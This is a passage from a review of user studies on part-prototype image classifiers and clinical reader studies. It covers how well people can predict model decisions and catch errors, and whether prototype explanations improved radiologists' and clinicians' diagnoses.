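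Readers may also not see the weights, or may find it hard to combine them with the activations. Suppose the emperor penguin's neck patch has an activation of 7, the royal penguin's crests have 5, and everything else has 0. The emperor's activation is higher, but with weights of 10 and 15 respectively, the royal penguin wins by 75 points to 70. A reader can't work this out without the weights, and even with them has to multiply and add correctly.

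### Guessing the class from ten prototypes

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested five part-prototype models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The models classified birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals.

The researchers first checked by computer whether each model still made the same decision when they kept only the ten most activated prototypes for each bird picture. This is a weaker requirement than a guarantee, which must hold whatever the activations of the other prototypes are. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their decisions, but ProtoPool kept only 12% with ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

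Workers then saw only pictures that had passed this check. Each picture appeared beside its ten prototypes, which were sorted by activation and shown with the regions they matched. Each prototype had a number standing for its class and a confidence figure, its activation as a percentage of the highest activation. ProtoPool's prototypes can belong to many classes, so each one had three class numbers. The workers had to guess which class the model had chosen, and they earned a reward only if they did sufficiently better than random guessing.

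The table gives the results for 607 of these explanations, along with two separate ratings described below.

| Model | Workers guessed the model's class | Prototype and matched region judged alike | Prototype judged clear by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% | 40.4% | 65.5% |
| TesNet | 92.9% | 43.0% | 95.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% | 35.0% | 60.3% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% | 36.7% | 51.8% |
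| ProtoPool | 48.8% | 31.7% | 61.1% |
| ProtoTree | – | 35.0% | 89.6% |

Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people understand how every model except ProtoPool reaches its decisions. But the task was easy for the other four models, because workers could answer without looking at the pictures. Adding up the confidence figures for each class number would usually give the right answer, and if all ten prototypes had the same class number, no adding was needed. The high scores therefore show that people can follow a tally of labelled evidence, but not that the images helped them.

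ProtoPool's explanations were harder to tally because each had up to 30 class numbers, and a prototype that several species share does little to distinguish them. The 48.8% figure also excludes decisions that ten prototypes could not reproduce. If workers did equally well on birds and we count every excluded decision as a failure, ten prototypes would let people work out only about 6% of ProtoPool's bird predictions.

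The paper does not report what accuracy guessing would achieve. That would depend on how many different class numbers appeared in each explanation, so how much 48.8% differs from chance is unknown.

### Do the matches look alike to people?

In a separate experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers two pairs of image regions at a time. Each pair consisted of a region in a new picture and the prototype it matched, which was one of the most important for classifying that picture. Workers chose the pair whose regions were more alike, or answered "both" or "none".

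For every model, workers judged fewer than half of the matches to be alike. The baseline was ACE, a method that groups similar image patches but doesn't classify pictures. Workers judged two patches from the same ACE group to be alike 30.6% of the time, only slightly less often than ProtoPool's matches. These percentages depend partly on the comparison, because workers may vote for a mediocre match when the other pair is worse.

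When workers judged TesNet's prototypes by themselves, they accepted 95.2% as showing a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. But they thought the prototype and the part it was matched to were alike in only 43.0% of matches, so the problem wasn't simply unclear prototypes. A person may recognise a prototype as a bird's beak and still not see why the model matched it to a particular part of the new picture.

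A model can classify accurately even when its matches don't look convincing. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of animals. It was about 88% accurate, even though its prototypes looked little like the regions they matched. The model classifies a fox correctly if the picture is closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if a person wouldn't consider them similar.

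### Spotting wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. Two came from the prototype models ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The other two were heat maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that influenced an ordinary classifier, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the picture.

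In the agreement task, people saw one explanation at a time and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation. For ProtoPNet, people saw the prototypes and the matching regions but not the similarity scores or weights, because pilot studies had suggested leaving out most technical details. They also rated how similar each prototype looked to its matching region.

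| Explanation (bird pictures) | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. ProtoPNet's explanations helped them somewhat to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but ProtoTree's hardly helped.

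Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes, and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations raised people's belief. Kim and colleagues left this group out because it would have had no relevant information with the species names hidden, but it would still have shown how often people accept a prediction by default. The 53.6% acceptance rate for ProtoPNet's wrong predictions is also close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

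A later experiment, reported in *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025), produced a worse result. The paper describes a method that adds prototype explanations to a classifier without changing its predictions. In a similar task with bird pictures, 60 online workers accepted 61.1% of the correct predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones, so the explanations were more convincing when the classifier was wrong. Another 60 workers did the task with ImageNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects and animals, and accepted 63.7% of the correct predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones.

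People answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so ProtoTree's poor result was not due to a general difficulty with decision trees. Kim and colleagues also asked people to name the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with, but accuracy was 52.8%, still not reliably better than chance.

### Picking the predicted class

In the distinction task, Kim and colleagues showed people four explanations for the same picture, each for a different species, and asked which explanation was for the correct species. For the prototype models, they used only pictures that the model had classified correctly. The correct species was therefore the one the model had predicted, so the results also measure how well people can work out the model's decision.

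With ProtoPNet, people chose correctly 54.5% of the time, about twice the chance level of 25%. But they did better with Grad-CAM's heat maps (71.2%), and the ProtoPNet studies took about twice as long on average (13.6 minutes compared with 6.9).

In the ProtoTree version of the task, the researchers showed the model's path only up to the last two steps, because the full tree of 511 nodes had overwhelmed people in the pilot studies. People judged whether the prototypes in those two steps were present, and their answers led to one of four species. They reached the right one 33.8% of the time. If the two judgements were independent and equally hard, people would have agreed with the model about a single prototype only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

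People's similarity ratings show the same problem. For ProtoTree, their correlation with the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

For ProtoPNet, the evidence of disagreement is weaker. Kim and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation, presumably because they gave the model's best match rank 1. They found −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Neither was statistically significant, but the printed p-values are consistent with a calculation from only ten data points, which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

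Some experiments give people only two options, the model's top two classes. The 2023 paper *This Looks Like Those* did this for ten bird pictures, showing the most activated prototypes for each class without the class probabilities. With ProtoPNet, crowd workers identified the predicted class 51.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The paper's own method, ProtoConcepts, illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one. If the patches are all the same shade of blue, for example, a reader can infer that colour matters. People shown these explanations chose correctly 62.1% of the time. But the extra patches may not account for the whole improvement, because ProtoConcepts also changes how the model defines and learns its prototypes.

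Borycki and colleagues used the same task, again with 60 workers for each collection. Workers scored 55.0% on birds and 56.8% on ImageNet. For comparison, they list bird results for other part-prototype models, including 60.0% for PIP-Net and 67.9% for LucidPPN. Their ProtoPNet figure is the 51.5% from *This Looks Like Those*, so the listed scores come from studies with different participants and pictures and give only a rough idea of which explanations work best.

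People's scores depend heavily on which classes they have to choose between. In *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), people scored 73% on ImageNet when they chose between explanations based on strongly activated classes and explanations based on random classes. The paper compares this with the 57% from the *EPIC* study, in which people had to tell the top two classes apart. Telling a likely class from a random one should be easier, so the gap is weak evidence about which explanations are better.

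The scores for ProtoPNet also look inconsistent. People scored 96.0% in one study, 54.5% in a second that gave them four options, and 51.5% in a third that gave them two. The first study showed class numbers and relative activations, which the others left out. This probably explains much of the difference, though the first study also excluded every picture for which ten prototypes were not enough. The gap between the other two is harder to explain, since choosing between two options should be easier than choosing among four. The two-option study used only ten pictures, so a few unusual ones could have lowered its average. Its options were also always the model's two highest-scoring classes, which may be very hard to distinguish.

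### Which reasons for failure can these experiments detect?

None of these experiments can separate all three reasons for a wrong guess.

| Experiment | Disagreement about similarity | Too few prototypes | Weights hidden or hard to add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davoodi and colleagues, guessing the class | No, because the class numbers were usually enough | Yes, but only through the computer check | Partly, because nobody saw the weights and errors could have other causes |
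| Davoodi and colleagues, comparing regions | Yes | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues, ProtoPNet | Yes, through the separate similarity ratings | No | No, because nobody saw scores or weights |
| Kim and colleagues, ProtoTree | Yes, because people judged the last two prototypes themselves | No | Not applicable, because ProtoTree does not add weighted activations |
| *This Looks Like Those*, two classes | Partly, because it varied the number of example patches | No | No, because the test did not vary this |

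To test whether people are shown too few prototypes, researchers would have to show some people five prototypes and others 20 from the same model. In the computer check, ProtoPool's decisions often changed when the model could use only ten prototypes. In those cases, a person who added up the ten prototypes perfectly would also have reached a different class from the full model's.

*DisParQ* (2026) tests similarity more directly. Its 120 participants saw a prototype and a new picture with four marked regions, and had to choose the region where the model located the prototype. They did not have to guess a class, so hidden weights and missing prototypes could not cause a wrong answer.

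### Does it help to show the contributions?

A pilot study from November 2026, in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams), comes closest to testing this. The paper presents IsoPartFormer, a model that analyses each part of a bird separately and adds up the evidence from parts and pairs of parts. Its explanations give each part's contribution as a percentage. The study compared IsoPartFormer with ProtoViT, whose explanations in the study showed matching regions but no percentages, and with two heat-map methods.

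Thirty-three people saw all four methods. For each picture, they chose from four options the explanation they thought belonged to the true species. Their choice matched the model's prediction in 51.5% of cases with IsoPartFormer and 46.5% with ProtoViT.

There were 99 answers for each method, so the difference is five answers. The two models also differed in much more than the percentages. Because the question was about the true species, someone who correctly identified the bird when the model was wrong would have lowered the simulatability score.

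In the paper's agreement task, people using IsoPartFormer's explanations, which included percentages, rejected only 40.8% of the model's wrong predictions. Their accuracy averaged over right and wrong predictions was 53.4%, compared with 64.6% for people using Grad-CAM.

Percentages may be a poor way to show contributions when people have to compare classes. In Tomczyk and colleagues' layout, the sizes of the percentages in an explanation always add up to 100%, so they do not show how many points a class received. In the penguin example, the royal penguin's points are 70% from the beak, 26% from the crests and 4% from the black back and white belly. The emperor's are 64% from the neck patch, 21% from the beak and 15% from the back and belly. These percentages do not show that one class has 115 points and the other 47.

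A reader shown activations and weights still has to multiply them and add up the products. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people handle this with tabular data. They asked 24 students to predict a neural network's judgements about wines or mushrooms from six attributes. One kind of explanation listed a weight for each attribute. During the test, the display left out the products and their total.

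Some students roughly multiplied and added the largest terms and ignored the small ones. Others looked only at whether an attribute was high or low and whether its weight was positive or negative. Both shortcuts work when one class is far ahead, but one student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. Close decisions in a prototype model would cause the same difficulty, with ten or more terms instead of six.

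In a larger study with 340 people, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that when the values were large, a general impression of the attributes worked better than rough calculation. People also found it harder to say how an attribute would have to change to alter the prediction than to predict the original answer. Printing each product and the total would make this arithmetic unnecessary, but the study did not involve prototypes, so it doesn't show how much printing them would help with a prototype model.

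The *EPIC* method (2025) chooses prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, but people still did only slightly better than chance with it. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 50 people tried to predict the decisions of a program that drives a simulated racing car. Half of them saw prototypes and the other half saw no explanation. This comparison can show whether seeing prototypes helps, but not whether seeing each prototype's contribution does.

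None of these studies isolates the effect of showing contributions, and there may be no published experiment that does. Such an experiment would give everyone the same model, pictures and prototypes, and vary only the numbers shown. One group could see the matching regions alone, another the activations as well, and another the contributions and class totals. To find out whether people still use the images, researchers could replace some of the prototype pictures with unrelated ones. If people's guesses stayed just as accurate, they would be relying only on the numbers.

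## Do breakdowns by prototype help medical experts decide?

Researchers use reader studies to test whether seeing a model's prototypes helps doctors reach a better diagnosis than seeing its prediction alone. In these studies, clinicians assess the same cases with different kinds of help.

In their November 2026 survey of medical imaging, Le and colleagues describe five levels of testing for prototype explanations, the last of which is such a study. The table shows the question at each level and how it applies to the penguin model.

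| Level | Question | Penguin model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch to prediction | If the model also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change without the prototypes? | Not applicable, because the class scores depend only on the prototypes |
| 2. Region to prototype | Does hiding the highlighted region lower the prototype's activation? | Yes. Hiding patch 4 lowers the royal beak's activation from 8 to 2 |
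| 3. Prototype to prediction | Does removing the prototype change the prediction? | Yes. Setting the royal beak's activation to 0 makes the emperor win |
| 4. Prototype to clinical concept | Do experts find the prototype meaningful? | Unknown until an expert examines it |
| 5. Explanation to clinician | Do people decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone? | Unknown without a reader study |

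An explanation can pass one level and fail another. For example, the hip X-ray prototypes that responded only to the type of view drove the prediction but did not show a fracture. The answer to the third question can also be a misleading "no" when a model has duplicate prototypes. Le and colleagues found no study that covers both the second and third questions, so none answers all five.

### Contribution scores in breast ultrasound

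Radiologists have used something close to a full breakdown in a study of breast cancer. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted ProtoPNet to three kinds of ultrasound image. B-mode is the ordinary greyscale picture, colour Doppler shows blood flow, and elastography shows how stiff the tissue is. The model, MUP-Net, has a separate encoder and ten prototypes for each kind. A prototype's activation is the average of its best few matches.

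The researchers also restricted which training images could become prototypes. Radiologists rate breast lesions on the BI-RADS scale, where 3 means probably benign, 4a to 4c mean increasing suspicion, and 5 means highly suspicious. For B-mode and Doppler, benign prototypes had to come from lesions rated 3 or 4a, and malignant ones from lesions rated 4c or 5, which kept borderline lesions out of the explanations. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis.

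Nine radiologists with one to 18 years of experience then assessed 120 lesions, half of them malignant. In the first phase, they worked alone, giving each lesion a BI-RADS rating and choosing between "benign" and "malignant". In the second phase, they saw the model's estimated probability of cancer and six prototypes with their contribution scores, one benign and one malignant prototype for each kind of image. They could then change their answers.

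Most of the nine radiologists' changes in suspicion were in the right direction. On malignant lesions, they became more suspicious 157 times and less suspicious 38 times. On benign lesions, they became less suspicious 73 times and more suspicious 42 times.

The benefit depended on the radiologists' experience. The table averages the individual results that Yan and colleagues report for the three radiologists in each group. It counts a rating of 4a or higher as a recommendation for biopsy.

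| Group | Benign lesions sent for biopsy | Malignant lesions sent for biopsy | Correct choice of benign or malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (1–2 years) | 48.9% → 42.8% | 81.1% → 87.8% | 65.5% → 73.0% |
| Middle (3–5 years) | 62.2% → 54.4% | 95.0% → 96.1% | 74.7% → 79.7% |
| Senior (10–18 years) | 53.9% → 53.9% | 98.9% → 98.3% | 80.8% → 83.3% |

The junior radiologists would have sent more cancers and fewer benign lesions for biopsy. The seniors' average biopsy rates hardly changed. As a group, the seniors got better at telling benign from malignant lesions only because one of the three improved in accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The other two did not change.

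Yan and colleagues report sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects, and specificity, the share of benign lesions a reader correctly clears. For the juniors, they report gains of 11.3% in sensitivity when only ratings of 4b or higher count as positive, and 6.3% in specificity when 4a counts too. For the seniors, they report gains of 7.6% in sensitivity for the choice between benign and malignant, and 6.9% in specificity at the 4a threshold.

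These pairs combine results from different thresholds, so neither describes a single improvement. The seniors' accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on a set with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, so if their 7.6% gain in sensitivity is in percentage points, their specificity on the same task must have fallen by about 2.6 points. The 6.9% gain in specificity conflicts with the individual results, in which the seniors recommended biopsies for the same share of benign lesions before and after. The article also states that eight of the nine radiologists recommended more biopsies of malignant lesions, but its table shows an increase for only three.

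The evidence about confidence is weaker still. Yan and colleagues conclude that the system made senior radiologists more confident, but they did not measure confidence on a scale. They used a questionnaire to ask whether the system had increased the reader's confidence, improved the decision, or both. All nine radiologists answered positively, but we can't tell which of these they meant or whether the seniors gained more confidence than the juniors.

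The main study cannot show that the breakdown caused the improvement either, because the radiologists saw the probability of cancer at the same time. They were also looking at each lesion for a second time, which might have changed some answers by itself. Yan and colleagues ran an additional test with the probability alone and report that readers made better assessments when they also had the explanations. But the article gives the figures only in a supplementary table and does not describe how the test worked, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give this result.

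### A larger gain, but from one prototype and a chart

A study of brain recordings found a bigger improvement. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a model for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Hospitals use EEG in intensive care to detect seizures and other harmful patterns. The model sorts each 50-second recording into one of six classes: seizure, four rhythmic or periodic patterns, and "other".

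Its 45 prototypes are whole recordings. Thirty each represent a single class, and the other 15 each represent a mixture of two classes, because many recordings fall between the standard categories. A mixed prototype starts with a weight of 1 for each of its two classes and −1 for the other four, so it initially separates its two classes from the others but does not affect the margin between those two.

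The software built for this model displays a breakdown for three prototypes, listing each one's similarity, its weight for the predicted class and the product of the two. Participants in the reader study saw a simpler screen, with one similar prototype and a bar chart of the six class probabilities.

Eight medical professionals completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Everyone improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. The average time per recording rose from 25 to 32 seconds with help.

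Barnett and colleagues randomised which condition came first, so practice is unlikely to explain much of the result. The average gain was 27 points for the five people who began without the model and 20 points for the three who began with it. If practice raised the first group's gain and lowered the second group's by the same amount, that amount was only about 3.5 points.

The recordings were easier than those in ordinary practice. Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed, whereas in the full collection two experts gave the same label only 52% of the time. The gain might therefore differ on ambiguous recordings.

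In the study, non-experts did better with this model than without one, but they might have improved just as much with the bar chart alone, without the prototype. One participant found it "useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the system was worst at finding comparable recordings. After the stage with the model, all seven people who answered a survey felt they had become better at recognising the patterns. Three felt that way after the stage without it.

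### Adding explanations to predictions

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians the prediction first and added the prototypes later to separate these effects. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as the head and consulting a growth chart. They are not trained to judge it by eye, so the participants were well qualified but not experts in this task.

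The study had three stages, at least 24 hours apart, with the same 65 images in each. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation.

The model is a ProtoPNet with 13 classes, each covering a range of about two weeks. It adds up weighted activations for each range and predicts the range with the highest score, whereas INSightR-Net and ExPeRT average the values attached to their prototypes. A prototype can count towards several ranges because fetuses of similar ages look alike.

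According to the study's supplement, Nicolson and colleagues shortened the explanations by setting every weight below 0.25 to zero and retraining the rest, which left 34 of the original 65 prototypes. Clinicians saw the four prototypes that contributed most to the predicted range's score. These accounted for 78.5% of that score on average, compared with 43.1% before this pruning.

That percentage describes the score for one age range, not its margin over the next. Because neighbouring ranges share prototypes, four prototypes that account for most of a score may still explain little about why the model chose one range over the next.

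| Average over the ten clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Spread of errors between clinicians (standard deviation) | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Estimates within the model's predicted range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
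| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The prediction reduced the average error by 7.8 days, and the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days. The second reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test for two separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both stages. A paired test on the ten individual changes they report gives a p-value of about 0.35, which is still not significant, and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study was therefore too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from the explanations.

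The order of the stages adds to the uncertainty. Everyone received the explanations last, when they were estimating ages from the same images for the third time. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or boredom could have reduced it. Randomising the order, or having a second group repeat the predictions-only stage instead of receiving explanations, would have helped separate the effect of the explanations from those of practice and boredom.

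Even with both kinds of help, the clinicians did worse than the model, whose average error on these images was 9.4 days. Most of them could have reduced their errors by copying it, so an explanation can improve accuracy by leading people to follow a good model, without helping them recognise its mistakes.

### Why some clinicians did worse

Individual clinicians varied widely around the average change of 1.4 days. When shown the explanations, six became more accurate and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days.

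Nicolson and colleagues describe how often five of the clinicians agreed with the model, meaning their estimates fell within its predicted range. The table combines these figures with the clinicians' comments on how the explanations influenced them.

| Clinician | Change in error after explanations were added | Agreement with the model | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 days | 49% → 98% | Seeing where the model looked improved trust and understanding |
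| 1 | −7.1 days | 29% → 37% | The model showed where to look but was sometimes "completely off" |
| 4 | −1.1 days | 100% → 100% | "Helped in estimation" |
| 6 | +0.4 days | 100% → 100% | Proven accuracy would be explanation enough |
| 8 | +4.4 days | 97% → 69% | "They made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

The results for clinicians 0 and 8 both fit the idea that accuracy depended on following the model. Clinician 0 began to agree with it almost every time and became more accurate, while clinician 8 stopped looking at some of its predictions and became less accurate. Clinician 1's result is harder to explain this way, because their error fell by just as much as clinician 0's with only a small rise in agreement.

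Several other comments concern the matches themselves. One clinician called the explanations "very confusing" because the heat maps and boxes often seemed unrelated to the image. A box might mark the back of the skull in one picture and the forehead in another, although the heads were in different positions. The clinician also noted that artefacts obscure part of the skull, so people cannot assess that area by eye even if the algorithm can.

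Another expert could not understand why some explanations referred to completely different ages. This may be due to the model's design, which lets a prototype support several age ranges, so one taken from an older fetus can legitimately add points to a younger range. A similar mismatch occurred in Narayanan and Bergen's weather model, where a wind pattern from phase 4 supported phase 3. A reader who assumes that a prototype always supports the label of its source picture will find such an explanation absurd, even when it accurately describes the calculation.

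Nicolson and colleagues suspect a broader mismatch between the explanations and how the clinicians work. Sonographers reason from measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the participants had used heat maps for image analysis. If they are right, training or a different display might help. The researchers did not measure mental effort, so they could not test for this mismatch.

Clinicians who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians knew whether the explanations were helping them. But they tested 47 links with the change in error and found three significant ones, when chance would produce about two. The clinicians also differed in ways the questionnaire did not capture. The one whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, wrote that it was interesting to see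 how the AI had reached its conclusion. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians before the final stage, including their age and experience, reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

The fetal-age study measured clinicians' trust in the model separately from their reliance on it, and the two did not change together. People often expect explanations to increase trust, and greater trust to make clinicians rely more on a model.

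Confidence rose slightly when the explanations appeared, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The researchers report this rise as significant (p = 0.014), but probably only because they treated every estimate as a separate observation. Their p-value for the earlier rise in confidence is far below 0.001, but with one observation for each of the ten participants, their test cannot give a value below about 0.002. Ratings from the same person are not independent, so these p-values overstate the evidence.

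The way the ratings changed is more informative than the average. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave more scores of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3, so they became more confident about some images and less confident about others. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these clinicians used the explanations to judge how sure they should be, but did not test whether the more confident estimates were also more accurate.

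If anything, the clinicians came to trust the algorithm less. Their agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, although the change was not significant (p = 0.084). Over the whole study, they also became less willing to use machine learning to estimate fetal age in their own practice, with average agreement falling from 4.30 to 3.50 (p = 0.046). The explanations may not have caused this decline, because the clinicians answered that question only before the first stage and after the last.

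The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − later estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the model predicts 24, and the clinician then settles on 22.6, the clinician has moved 2.6 of the 4 weeks toward the prediction. The weight of advice is therefore 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. This was also the average in the second stage. With explanations, the average was 0.71, but the difference was not significant.

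More reliance is desirable only when the model is right, so Nicolson and colleagues also measure whether reliance is appropriate. They count a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's prediction when it was closer to the true age than the clinician's first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was no closer. With explanations, 69.2% of responses were appropriate, compared with 65.8% without them (p = 0.3). In the final stage, clinicians ignored a better prediction about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

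People can score well on this measure without distinguishing good predictions from bad ones. If the model were closer to the truth on 80% of the images, a clinician who always moved towards it would score 80%. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to examine the cases where the model is wrong.

### When the model is wrong

An evaluation with six radiologists tested prototype explanations on lung scans, and the result was discouraging. *Proto-Caps* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant, scores attributes of the nodule that radiologists use in diagnosis, and illustrates each attribute with a prototype. The radiologists saw the prediction alone, with the attribute scores, or with both the scores and the prototypes.

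The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model's prediction was correct, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists still said that the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria and gave useful guidance. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the prediction is right or wrong can raise average accuracy if the model is usually right, but it does not help a doctor catch the model's errors. Prototypes always appeared with attribute scores, so only comparing the second and third displays could isolate the prototypes' effect.

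Yan and colleagues are more optimistic about breast ultrasound. In a questionnaire about each lesion, they asked radiologists whether they agreed with the estimated risk, whether the prototypes resembled the lesion, and whether the contribution scores reflected the importance of each kind of image. When the model was wrong, most radiologists rejected its risk estimate and contribution scores but still accepted the prototypes as similar. Yan and colleagues therefore think the explanations could help doctors keep to a correct diagnosis.

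The same answers suggest that judging how well the prototypes match is a poor way to detect errors, since the prototypes looked right even when the prediction was wrong. The contribution scores seem more promising because the radiologists did object to them. But they may have rejected the scores because they already disagreed with the prediction. The questionnaire recorded opinions, so it does not show whether the scores helped anyone avoid a mistake.

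The most experienced radiologist agreed with the risk estimate for only 10.8% of the lesions, but accepted the prototypes for 87.5% and the contribution scores for 80.8%. The radiologist's accuracy in classifying lesions as benign or malignant was 85.0% both before and after seeing them.

### How many studies have tested this?

Le and colleagues count only two studies that tested prototype explanations with people. They describe one, the fetal-age study, as the only reader study with clinicians. The other had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert.

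This count covers only 26 of the 486 studies in the survey. Le and colleagues analysed 101 studies closely, and these 26 are the ones with explanations by parts or cases. They selected the classification and segmentation studies among the 101 mainly for new contributions to prototype design.

MUP-Net is not among the 22 classification studies selected for the survey. The survey does not discuss the omission, but it is probably due to a rule that classification studies could not use only private data. Yan and colleagues evaluated their model only on images from two hospitals, and they have not made those images public for reasons of patient privacy. The rule did not apply to the fetal-age study because the survey places age estimation among the less common tasks, for which it kept every eligible study.

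The EEG study was not eligible for the survey, which covers images and excludes one-dimensional signals. The survey also seems to have missed the radiologists' evaluation of Proto-Caps. It does include an earlier paper on what appears to be the same model, but the evaluation was published separately.

Adding these three studies brings the total to at least five, four of them with medical professionals. Those four had 33 participants between them.

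## What do experts ask of a breakdown?

Developers of prototype models often assume that doctors will recognise their own reasoning in the explanations. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) argues that prototypes should suit radiologists, who compare a new image with images they have seen before. In four studies, researchers showed prototypes to specialists or trainees and recorded their reactions, but did not ask open questions about what a breakdown should contain. The participants rated or sorted what they were shown, so their needs have to be inferred from what they accepted, what they rejected and a few remarks.

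### Do the prototypes mean anything to a specialist?

Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast lesions in digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. Two radiologists rated the clinical relevance of five benign and five malignant prototypes from 1 to 5, and also rated 22 matches between a prototype and a new image. Finally, they saw the five most activated prototypes for each of 22 lesions and rated how much they trusted the classification.

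Carloni's study, first published in 2022, used ordinary mammograms and had one radiologist with 16 years of experience rate the prototypes. She also rated the strongest match in each of 30 images and an explanation of each classification that showed the two most activated prototypes.

The table gives the share of ratings that counted as acceptable. In the tomosynthesis study, this meant at least 3 out of 5.

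| What the radiologists rated | Tomosynthesis, two radiologists | Mammograms, one radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 7 of 10 (average score 3.4) | 50% |
| Malignant prototypes | 2 of 10 (average 1.9) | About 88% |
| Matches | 24 of 44 (average 2.85) | 20 of 30 |
| Explanations | 20 of 44 (average 2.55) | 50% for benign predictions, 89% for malignant ones |

Carloni also reports average scores, such as 4.4 for malignant prototypes, but the formula weights each rating by its own value, so ratings of 1 and 5 average 4.3 instead of 3. The percentages are therefore safer to compare.

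The two studies differ on which prototypes make clinical sense. Carloni suggests that signs of cancer, such as an irregular edge, are easy to spot and justify further tests even if they appear in only one view, while a benign judgement requires a careful look at both views. This explanation fits the mammogram results but not the tomosynthesis results, where the radiologists rejected most of the malignant prototypes. Berti and colleagues blame their data, which included only 76 scans with cancer, from 39 patients.

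A difference in taste between the raters is a less likely reason, because the radiologist Chiara Iacconi co-authored both studies and probably rated both sets. But there are so few prototypes that chance could account for much of the reversal. Neither study can show whether ProtoPNet generally learns better prototypes for cancer or for benign lesions, so someone has to inspect the prototypes of each trained model.

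In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of learning prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. One model learned its prototypes from recordings labelled with diagnoses, much as ProtoPNet does. The other, ProtoSSL, first learned prototypes from unlabelled recordings and then assigned them to diagnoses.

The readers were seven final-year medical students with training in ECG interpretation, not cardiologists. They saw 20 ECGs, five for each of four diagnoses, without knowing which model was which. They first judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, then whether it was a convincing match for the new ECG.

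| Students' judgement | ProtoSSL | Model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Match is convincing | 82.9% | 67.9% |

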